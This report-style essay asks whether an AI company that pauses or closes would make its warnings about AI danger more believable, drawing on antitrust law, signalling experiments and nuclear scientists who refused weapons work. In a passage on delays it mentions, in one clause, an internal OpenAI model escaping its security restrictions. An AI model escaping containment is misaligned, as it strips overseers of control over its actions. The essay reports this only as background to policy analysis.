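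Felstead applied this to Alaga and Schuett's scheme. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal pact carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

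Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about a catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from states, which can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

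Officials could reduce the antitrust risk by issuing guidance on safety agreements. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given danger level would largely remove it, because developers wouldn't need an agreement with each other to obey the law. Without either, a company that stops alone has an advantage, since it needs no agreement with its rivals and can act before the antitrust questions are settled.

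### What a conditional promise is worth

A company that never intends to pause can still promise to pause if every rival does, provided it thinks they won't. Suppose a pause would cost it $10 billion and it sees a 1% chance that every rival will pause. The promise then has an expected cost of $100 million, which could be a reasonable price for a reputation for responsibility. At a 50% chance, the expected cost would be $5 billion, and an insincere company would be more hesitant to make the promise. It could also break the promise after its rivals paused and suffer only embarrassment.

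Even in the assurance game, the promise proves little by itself. A company that plans to race still gains by persuading its rival to pace, because it gets 3 if the rival paces and 2 if the rival races. The rival knows this and has reason to discount the promise.

Outsiders can learn more from what a company does to bring about the condition. It could name the test result that would make it stop, let inspectors in before its rivals do, or lobby for a law that would bind everyone, including itself. Anthropic has accepted embedded evaluators, which counts in its favour. But its June offer did not specify a trigger, which is a weakness because a rival that wanted to accept would not know what it was agreeing to.

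People who favour conditional restraint have a good argument against simply stopping, which is that it removes a party whose cooperation the others need. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that might resume can tell its rival that they will either pace together and each get 4 or race together and each get 2. Once the company has closed for good, it can't make that threat, and the rival can race alone for 5. The remaining developers would also lose its engineers' help in working out how to check compliance with any agreement, unless the company kept some of them on for this.

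The case for stopping only if others stop weakens the longer nobody negotiates, because a company that waits for a deal keeps adding to the danger. If every company will stop only after the others do, none will ever stop, even if all of them are sincere.

One way out is for a company to stop first for a fixed time and announce that it will extend the pause only if its rivals also stop. It would make a real sacrifice, like a company that closed, but could still threaten to resume. Experiments on leading by example and the record of companies' pauses in 2026 could help show whether rivals would follow or just take the lead. The company would at least have to say in advance how long it would wait and what would count as following. Otherwise its rivals could make a small gesture, and its own investors could call that enough.

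## Does giving up profit or position make a warning more believable?

A company may give up little by making a conditional promise to stop, but it gives up profit if it closes a profitable business. Dickens hopes that officials would believe a company that made this sacrifice. Economists and political scientists have worked out when a sacrifice should make a claim credible, and experimenters have tested the idea on threats of war, solar panels and climate talks. None of these experiments involved an AI company, so their relevance depends on how closely their settings resemble an AI company's situation.

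### What a cost can prove

Suppose two companies warn that AI could kill everyone. One means it and would pay up to $50 billion to be believed, because it thinks this might lead to a law that saves everyone, including its directors. The other would pay up to $2 billion, because it wants publicity and rules that burden its competitors. Both would give a warning that was free or cost $1 billion, so such a warning wouldn't help anyone tell them apart. Only the sincere company would give one that cost $10 billion. The cost of a warning is therefore evidence of sincerity only if it is more than an insincere company would pay but still within what a sincere one would.

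On these numbers, a company worth $500 billion could prove its sincerity for a small fraction of what it would lose by closing. A sincere company might also refuse to close because it values being believed at less than $500 billion. For closing to be good evidence of sincerity, the loss also has to fall on the people who make the decision. Directors who had already sold most of their shares would be closing the company largely at other people's expense.

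*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which discusses how AI developers can show good intentions, uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to stand for. Few signals are impossible to fake, so a sacrifice usually changes the odds without settling the matter. Say an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's warnings are sincere. She expects half of all sincere companies to make a certain sacrifice, and one in twenty insincere ones to make it for some hidden reason. If the company makes it, the chance that it is sincere becomes

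(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 81%.

She still has to decide whether the company is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She also thinks a well-informed board would become convinced of the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. If she knew for certain that one board was convinced, her estimate should rise from 10% to 25%. If two other boards had independently studied the same question and honestly concluded that there was no serious danger, her estimate would fall to about 8%, below where she started.

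But boards that keep building haven't necessarily concluded that it's safe. Amodei says the danger is serious and builds anyway, and others may build because it is profitable. An official who understood this would treat their decision to continue as weak evidence of safety, and the closure would keep most of its force as a warning.

### Paying now and promising to pay later

States have a similar problem when they threaten each other, because a country bluffing will make the same threats as one that isn't. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a threat credible. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

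A completed shutdown is mostly a sunk cost, because the staff and customers have left and the company can't get them back by changing its mind. Announcing a shutdown gives up very little, though, so officials might reasonably wait to see whether the company goes through with it.

All a public statement can do is bind a company, and it does so only if breaking the promise would hurt. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause is a discouraging example. When the company dropped it, chief science officer Jared Kaplan said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical history on a technology blog, notes that the pledge was in force when Anthropic was worth $183 billion and had been dropped by the time it was worth $380 billion. The value rose for other reasons, but if investors or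 customers punished the company at all, the penalty was too small to notice. Officials should therefore give less weight to the next such promise, from Anthropic or anyone else.

A delay falls between the two, since the company loses money for as long as it lasts but can end it at any time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic put off training its next model, it also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model to help improve later ones. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic had lost very little money from either measure. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay. That makes the decision better evidence of his sincerity than OpenAI's delay in September, which followed an internal model's escape from its security restrictions. But OpenAI's incident may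 give officials better evidence of danger than Anthropic's delay does.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, called fixed future payments of this kind installment costs. He also described reducible costs, which someone pays in advance and gets back, at least partly, by following through. For example, an AI company could deposit $10 billion with an independent trustee and recover it only if it trained no larger model for two years. If the company kept its word, it would lose nothing and would still exist at the end of the two years.

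In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these four kinds of cost to AI. It cited Anthropic's decision to hold back the first version of Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue it might never recover. This is a generous reading, since outsiders could not observe the sacrifice at the time and still can't tell how much money it involved. CSET also cautioned that companies and governments may judge costs differently, and that officials may misread a signal if they don't know the context. A legislator, for example, might not know whether a six-week delay was a large sacrifice or a routine schedule change. Anthropic's stock market listing should help a little, because the share price gives everyone an estimate of what its owners would lose if it closed.

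### Threats of war

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from some disputed territory. Each person learned about one kind of cost, which was either 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running up to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

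| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: already paid, whatever X does | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: due if X backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment: due over time, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: already paid, returned if X follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable, but low ones did no better than no cost at all. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and even high ones were not clearly better than none. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both the high and low levels. Quek thinks his results fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of resolve. If so, a company that delays a model for a few weeks may persuade nobody, especially if people know it could have done much more.

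These results call for caution because the wording alone seems to have mattered about as much as the cost did. When the cost is zero, all four descriptions amount to the same free threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Ratings may also differ from behaviour. In games that Quek ran earlier, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not a player had sunk costs.

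The participants were also ordinary adults, whereas an AI company that shut down would need to convince politicians. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon partly filled this gap in 2018 by giving a similar test to members of Israel's parliament. Sunk costs and tied hands both made threats more credible to the politicians, as they did to the public, but how credible each politician found the threats depended on their existing views on foreign policy. A legislator who already thinks AI risk is exaggerated may likewise discount a sacrifice that a colleague finds convincing.

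The larger difference between a threat and a warning is that a threat is about what the speaker will do. A country that makes a large sacrifice to threaten war gives good evidence that it will fight, because fighting is its own choice. When a company gives up a lot of profit or position to warn about AI, that is good evidence of what its directors believe, but how dangerous AI is doesn't depend on their resolve.

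### Advocates who follow their own advice

Other experiments have tested whether people trust advocates more when those advocates act on their own advice. *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) studied a campaign to get households in 58 American towns to install solar panels. Volunteers in each town urged their neighbours to take part, and those who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't.

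Volunteers who installed panels may have been keener to begin with, so the researchers looked at whether each volunteer's house was suitable for panels, since someone with a shaded roof can't install them however keen they are. The results still suggested that installing panels itself made volunteers more persuasive. The researchers then ran three randomised online experiments with 1,805 people in all. In one, 200 people read an appeal from a volunteer and rated how likely they would be to install panels on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.06 if the volunteer had panels and 3.97 if he didn't, a fairly large difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation.

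Another experiment helps explain why. Kraft-Todd and colleagues told 399 people that they had overheard the volunteer's private opinion of solar power. A volunteer who had no panels but believed in them got an average rating of 4.89, while one who had installed them but thought they were no good got 2.46. The installation had persuaded people mainly because it showed what the volunteer believed, and it mattered much less once they had overheard the volunteer's opinion.

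This suggests that a leak could partly substitute for shutting down an AI company. If private messages showed that the directors feared their own product, officials would have strong evidence that the company's warnings were sincere, without anyone giving up a business. It also suggests that a shutdown would do little to persuade people who thought they knew the real reason for it, such as a failed funding round.

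The solar study's setting is very different from lobbying a legislature. The volunteers asked their neighbours to do what they had done themselves, which could save each household money. A company that closed would be asking politicians to impose restraint on other companies. It would be more like the volunteers if it urged engineers elsewhere to resign, although installing solar panels doesn't put anyone's career at risk. The effect also shrank to about a third of a standard deviation when the researchers tested less accepted behaviour, such as buying only used goods, and closing a successful AI company is much less accepted than that.

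Research on climate scientists is more relevant because it measures support for laws. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016) reported two online surveys in which people were much less willing to take advice on saving energy from a researcher who used a lot of it. In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber tested whether a researcher's energy use also affected support for the policies he recommended. They had 3,646 Americans read about a distinguished researcher who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When someone in the audience asked about his home, he described either a modest one with a low energy bill or a large one with a high bill.

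On a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher's average credibility was 0.51 with the modest home and 0.07 with the large one. Support for his policy changed by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for most of the policies, and by only 0.07 for renewable energy, which was already popular. The effect was about 22% of the scale for credibility and about 5% for policy support. A large gain in a speaker's credibility may therefore add little support for the policy.

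This is probably the best available guide to how a shutdown would affect public opinion, and it supports a modest version of Dickens's claim. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey straight after reading a short story. Attari and colleagues point out that legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion, and that nobody had checked how long the effects last. A shutdown would be far more dramatic than a researcher's energy bill and would stay in the news for longer, so its effect could be larger, but it would also face organised opposition from companies with a lot to lose, which the imaginary researcher did not.

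In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues also found that a researcher who had given up flying, or cut their energy use at home, was about as credible as one who had always lived modestly. Partial reform worked nearly as well as complete reform. This is good news for a company that has spent years developing frontier AI, but it weakens the argument for closing, because a less drastic step might win back most of the lost trust. Quek's results suggest that the company would still have to give up enough for people to take the step seriously.

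### Arguing against one's interest

People are also more likely to believe speakers who argue against their own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, students read arguments attributed to either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for giving the courts less power, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for giving them more. Adam Berinsky later studied the false rumour that Barack Obama's health reforms would create "death panels", and found that a correction worked especially well when it came from a Republican, whose party stood to gain from the rumour.

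The health-care example is useful because it involves a real political dispute, though again the audience was the public. In both studies, people could easily tell what the speaker stood to gain or lose. This is harder to tell with AI companies. When a chief executive says his product might kill everyone, some listeners think he is hurting his sales and others think he is boasting about its power. A shutdown would make the loss much clearer.

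A sacrifice can also make people angry. In experiments that Monin, Sawyer and Marquez published in 2008, some participants went along with a task that had racist implications and then learned that another person had refused on principle. They disliked the refuser, whereas people who had only watched did not. The resentment seems to have come from feeling judged, since it disappeared when participants first wrote about a quality or value important to them. Similarly, research on vegetarians suggests that meat-eaters think worse of them after considering how vegetarians might judge meat-eaters.

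Engineers and executives at rival companies are like the participants who went along. If a company shut down and said that nobody decent should build frontier AI, their views might harden, even if they privately had doubts. Legislators are more like the people who only watched, unless they have spent years promoting the industry or have AI companies in their districts. So the same announcement could impress a parliament and offend the engineers whose norms it was meant to change. The company might do better with engineers if it explained its own decision and let them draw their own conclusions, although such restraint would seem strange when the danger is to everyone's lives.

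### Companies that warn while building

Critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture, which means getting regulators to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation, accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Heidy Khlaaf also didn't take the company's warnings at face value, but she thought it did too little to prevent harm. She works at the AI Now Institute, which thinks developers pay too little attention to the harm their products already do, and she described Anthropic's safety reputation as a "veneer" that it had used for marketing.

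Restraint can meet with scepticism even when it involves a sacrifice. In 2026, Anthropic postponed releasing its Mythos model because of what hackers might do with it. TPI Media Group reported a mixture of alarm and scepticism in response, and observed that awe of the technology was good for business and for a possible stock market listing. The delay was also less of a sacrifice than it seemed, because Mythos still went to forty companies, according to the group's blog.

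The listing also made people suspicious of the slowdown calls. The blogger who criticised Anthropic's broken promises noted how closely its June essay followed its filing to go public, but refused to conclude that the warnings were marketing, because intentions can't be inferred from a sequence of dates. That seems right, since a company that was sincerely worried and one that wanted attention could both have published the essay that week.

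After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman and Musk agreed, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* listed ways their companies could benefit. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A voluntary slowdown might delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. The slowdown would also give companies time to earn back what they had spent, and a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving. These benefits don't show that the three executives were insincere, but they make the executives' agreement weak evidence of sincerity.

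Closing would answer most of these suspicions, because a company with no products can't profit from rules that hurt its competitors. Under a freeze, by contrast, the company would still be selling its old models, so if it asked for a law against training better ones, it would be asking the government to protect its sales. It could avoid this by giving up the profits from those models or supporting a law that restricted them too.

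### Trust in builders and independent experts

People who defend staying at the frontier can reply that governments listen to companies because companies know the technology. An official who wants to know what the newest model can do has to ask its developer, and a company that closed would soon be out of date. Governments also react to products, without any company having to close. In June 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

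But people may not trust a developer even if it is well informed. In a Pew Research Center report published in 2025, more than half of American adults and more than half of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. A 2023 international survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG found that people had more confidence in universities and research institutions than in commercial companies to develop and govern AI in the public's interest. Both surveys are old by the standards of this industry. Their questions were about conduct, not whether people believed companies' warnings, and neither survey covered a company that had given up its business.

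A former developer might be unusually well placed to give a warning for a while, because it would have both inside knowledge and independence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat and several researchers who resigned from AI companies have had some of both. A company could provide more evidence than one person could, including test results and internal records, which it could publish when it closed. No sacrifice can show that a warning is right, but this evidence would help, because officials could give it to independent experts instead of relying on the directors' judgment.

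### When a failing company closes

Some of Dickens's critics expect people to dismiss a shutdown as a business failure. The earlier arithmetic shows when that would be justified. The official's estimate rose from 30% to 81% because insincere companies were one-tenth as likely as sincere ones to make the sacrifice. But a nearly bankrupt company may close whether or not it is worried about extinction. If sincere and insincere companies in that position are equally likely to close, the official's estimate stays at 30%.

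A struggling company can still give up its models, chips and research. These would be worth a lot to competitors, and an owner who cared only about money would sell them to the highest bidder. If the directors turned down such an offer, published it, and deleted the models, observers couldn't attribute the sacrifice to bankruptcy. Creditors might have the legal power to stop the directors, who would therefore have to act while the company could still pay its debts.

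## Scientists who refused or left nuclear weapons work

Experiments can measure how people rate a sacrifice a few minutes after reading about it, but not whether people still listen to the person who made it ten years later. The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence about these longer-term effects. A few physicists refused to work on the atomic bomb, at least one left before it was finished, and many others built it and then campaigned to control it. We can ask whether refusing or leaving brought moral authority, and whether that authority changed what governments did.

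### Why Rotblat left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began atomic bomb research in Britain because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. In early 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project was designing the American bomb. He left that December, and his colleagues tested the first bomb seven months later.

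Rotblat explained his reasons publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat 1985). The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published the essay, said he was telling the story for the first time. In *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. They were then America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day. Conversations with the physicist Niels Bohr then made Rotblat worry about a nuclear arms race. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be".

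The news about Germany seems to have been decisive. Jeremy Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat shortly before his death in 2005, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Groves's remark had shocked Rotblat but was not what finally made him leave. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner, which supports this account. His justification for working on the bomb depended on a rival, and he stopped because he learned that the rival had dropped out, not because he thought building the bomb was wrong in all circumstances. He admitted in 1985 that he might do the same again in a similar war.

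Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. He said the most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. An AI company that says it builds only because of its rivals would face similar temptations to continue if those rivals stopped.

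Historians have since complicated Rotblat's account. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes a meeting at which Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that Rotblat had partly been pushed out. Rotblat was in the British team but had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In late 1944 the British and Americans were quarrelling over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris with what they knew, and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had reason to simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British. Chadwick also wanted Rotblat back in Liverpool to rebuild the physics department there. Rotblat's wife was missing in occupied Poland, and he warned in his essay that he was leaving out personal matters that might be important.

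Some details of his account also look wrong. He wrote that a box containing all his documents had vanished on the train to New York, but his archive turned out to hold many papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) considers how such contradictions could have arisen. But Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start, which makes the remark at dinner more believable. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, thinks the departure was "far more complicated" than the 1985 account suggests, "but no less noble". Rotblat may have had several reasons for leaving, and the authorities may have been glad to lose someone who sincerely objected to the work.

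*Joseph Rotblat*, a profile by Pugwash, the organisation he helped to found, calls him the only Manhattan Project scientist to resign on moral grounds. Holdren (2005), in *Retrospective*, makes nearly the same claim. Bernstein said more cautiously that Rotblat was the only one "as far as I know". That caution is sensible, because the project had thousands of scientists and engineers at many sites, and security officers would have wanted any other objectors to keep quiet too. Rotblat is at least the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for this reason before Hiroshima.

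Because of the secrecy, his departure could also hardly work as a signal or an example to others at Los Alamos, who didn't know his reasons. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was false, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and threatened to arrest him if he did. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife.

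### Fallout and the campaign against the bomb

When Rotblat got home, he ran nuclear physics at Liverpool rather than campaigning full-time. According to Brown, he taught people he knew would go on to work on the British atomic programme. But the bombing of Japan horrified him, and he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics. He took a post at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London in 1950.

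In 1946 Rotblat helped to set up the Atomic Scientists' Association, which sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around Britain by train. The association shows one danger of relying on insiders. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that when the government decided to build a British bomb, vice-presidents with close ties to the establishment virtually vetoed any anti-nuclear statement. They had access to the government and would not risk losing it by criticising the bomb.

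Rotblat became publicly known through his work on fallout. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, codenamed Bravo, showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. The BBC invited Rotblat to explain the new weapon on television, where he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A few months later a Japanese scientist told him what the dust contained, and Rotblat worked out that the bomb had three stages. Fission (splitting heavy atoms) set off fusion (joining light ones), which then caused much more fission. The last stage produced most of the fallout, which was far greater than American officials had admitted. Rotblat published his analysis in 1955 despite official opposition, and it added to public alarm about testing.

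Russell was then collecting signatures for a statement warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Albert Einstein signed it just before he died, and it became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Russell asked Rotblat, one of its eleven signatories, to chair the press conference in July 1955. Russell expected technical questions, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project.

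Rotblat therefore first gained public influence because he had helped build the bomb and understood fallout. A few friends may have known why he left Los Alamos, but the journalists at the press conference had no way to know. Leaving probably made it easier for him to speak, since he no longer had a weapons job or a security clearance to lose. It also harmed him, because the old spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the Nuclear Museum.

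### What Pugwash changed

The Manifesto called for a conference of scientists, and a rich industrialist, Cyrus Eaton, offered to pay for one in his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met there, including some from the Soviet Union and China. The organisers thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants founded the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which Rotblat helped to run for most of his life. They met in private and spoke for themselves, not their governments.

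At first many people in the West suspected Pugwash of serving Soviet propaganda, and staff of a US Senate subcommittee wrote a report on it in 1961. Rotblat protected its reputation by keeping it independent. In 1960 he opposed a Soviet request that Pugwash send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. The Soviet scientist who had presented the request thanked him privately afterwards.

Supporters often give Pugwash a good deal of credit for the arms control treaties that followed. Rethinking Security (2025) repeats the common claim that Pugwash laid the foundations for the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Francis Sejersted, chair of the Norwegian Nobel Committee, was more careful in *Award ceremony speech*, saying Pugwash had "probably played a not insignificant part" in the processes that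 led to such agreements. A 1972 Soviet report, summarised in slides at the physics institute ICTP, lists six treaties that supposedly grew out of Pugwash proposals. But its author, Mikhail Millionshchikov, led the Soviet Pugwash group and was trying to persuade his government to keep supporting Pugwash.

The ABM Treaty, which strictly limited defences against incoming nuclear missiles, is one of the better documented cases. American scientists had two arguments for the limits. If one side built a defence, the other could overwhelm it by building more missiles, which would speed up the arms race. And in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first, because its defence would then have to stop only the few missiles the enemy had left. Many Soviet scientists initially saw nothing wrong with defending their country.

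In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used archives in Moscow to investigate what changed their minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American arguments in January 1964 but had become more sympathetic by the end of that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him credited the meetings. Soviet scientists also used their access to the country's leaders to argue against missile defences. In slides for Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel makes the stronger claim that these scientists "convinced their leadership".

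That last step is the hardest to prove. Soviet leaders could also see that missile defences were expensive and didn't work very well, and some Soviet citizens turned against them after reading American arguments, without attending any meetings. The American government could also offer to give up its own missile defence in return. Pugwash probably helped the Soviet leaders accept the treaty, or accept it sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

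The negotiations over the 1963 test ban include one documented case of an idea passing from scientists to governments. At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground tests without foreign inspectors. The Soviet government took up the idea within months. But the American and Soviet governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty didn't ban underground tests, so it didn't need the stations.

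Researchers have had trouble going further. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, mentions the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the historian Lodovica Clavarino points out that Rotblat himself wrote many of the works about Pugwash. She wants more study of Pugwash's effect on military policy.

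Even if Pugwash deserves most of the credit its supporters give it, its success would not show that scientists gained influence by refusing to build weapons. Many of the American participants had built weapons or advised their government about them, and the Soviet participants mattered because Soviet leaders trusted them. The meetings worked because experts on both sides respected each other and could speak to people in power. Rotblat contributed his independence and decades of organising.

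Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos brought him recognition much later. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) cites the Manifesto and his work for Pugwash but doesn't mention Los Alamos. But in his speech at the ceremony, Sejersted praised Rotblat's "great moral courage" in leaving and said that it had not been necessary to let the genie out of the bottle. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995), Sejersted told reporters that the prize was also partly a protest against nuclear tests by France and China. The treaties of the 1960s and 1970s were decades old by then, so Rotblat's fame for leaving can't have helped bring them about.

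### Refusals by other scientists

Lise Meitner helped explain nuclear fission after fleeing Nazi Germany for Sweden. She refused an invitation to join the British physicists going to the Manhattan Project, according to Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*. "I will have nothing to do with a bomb", she said. Marnham, in *Literary Review*, says Max Born also wanted no part in the project, and Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* lists the Italian physicist Franco Rasetti as another who refused. None of these refusals noticeably delayed the bomb or changed how governments used it. Meitner's was so little known that American newspapers in August 1945 credited her with a large part in creating the weapon. People admire her refusal now, but that admiration came too late to affect any decision about the bomb.

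Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. A researcher at an aircraft company later asked him for a copy of a report that might help with guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his letter in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947, under the title *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that he would not publish any more work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", though he conceded that the researcher could easily get the report elsewhere. Einstein praised his stand, and Wiener became a well-known voice on the responsibilities of scientists, so refusing brought him some moral authority. But the armed forces continued to develop guided missiles, and it is hard to point to any policy that his letter changed.

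In April 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists, who became known as the Göttingen Eighteen, declared that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. The chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted nuclear weapons for the army and had described the smaller ones as little more than a development of artillery. The scientists replied that each of these smaller weapons could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, and they urged West Germany to give up nuclear weapons of every kind. The group included Born and three other Nobel laureates, Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. Some members, including Heisenberg, had worked on Germany's nuclear programme during the war.

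Adenauer at first told the Eighteen that they didn't understand foreign policy, but within days he invited several of them to talks. The government then declared that it would not produce nuclear weapons and had no reason to ask the scientists to help. This conceded little, because West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them. Adenauer won an absolute majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to let the army have nuclear-capable weapons within NATO. The warheads were American and stayed in American custody, and West Germany never acquired its own. The Eighteen might have been very hard to replace in a German bomb programme, but the government didn't need them while an ally would supply the bombs. They had more effect on public opinion, since their statement helped start a large protest movement.

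The largest refusal concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly from space. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept SDI research money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academics had signed, roughly 3,700 of them professors and senior researchers and 2,800 graduate students. More than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments had signed.

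The boycott didn't leave the programme short of researchers, because SDI officials still had far more applications than they could fund. But the organisers also worried about how university participation would look, since one official had suggested that funding researchers at famous universities would make the programme easier to sell to Congress. The pledge gave the programme's opponents a way to show that many physicists thought it was a bad idea.

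Congress cut the Pentagon's request for SDI by about a fifth for 1985, before the pledge existed, by about a quarter for 1986 and by about a third for 1987. The growing cuts fit the idea that the pledge had an effect, but a new law to reduce the deficit was also putting pressure on all spending. Congress still raised SDI's budget each year, from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to $3.2 billion in 1987. The pledge may have helped to limit that growth.

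David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long advised the US Navy, resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1985 because he thought nobody could ever trust the software that would run the system. He published his technical reasons and took them to Congress. He had no general objection to military work and was giving up a well-paid role, so critics could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist or question his sincerity. But legislators who listened to him also heard an expert explain why the system would fail, so we can't tell how much his resignation added to the effect of his technical argument.

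### Scientists who built the bomb and then campaigned

The scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project had inside access and knew more about the bomb than anyone else, but they had little influence on policy before Hiroshima. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck sent the Secretary of War a report that advised against using the bomb on civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. The following month Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the US government to start bomb research, gathered about 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman. The government bombed Hiroshima anyway, and the petition didn't reach Truman beforehand.

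After Hiroshima the same scientists suddenly had an audience. They formed local groups, which joined together as the Federation of American Scientists, and lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling nuclear energy. In 1946 Congress passed a law that put a civilian commission in charge instead. This is probably the clearest policy success in any of these cases. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed at the United Nations.

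Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, opposed the hydrogen bomb, as a government advisory committee did in 1949, but later helped design it. He became an adviser to President Eisenhower and did some of the technical work for the test ban negotiations. In 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, another designer of the hydrogen bomb, published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how cheap decoys could defeat missile defences.

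Bethe and other critics of the missile-defense system might have had no influence if the army had not planned to put its nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities. According to von Hippel, Congress started listening to the scientists only after suburban residents objected. The system survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and the ABM Treaty restricted it three years later.

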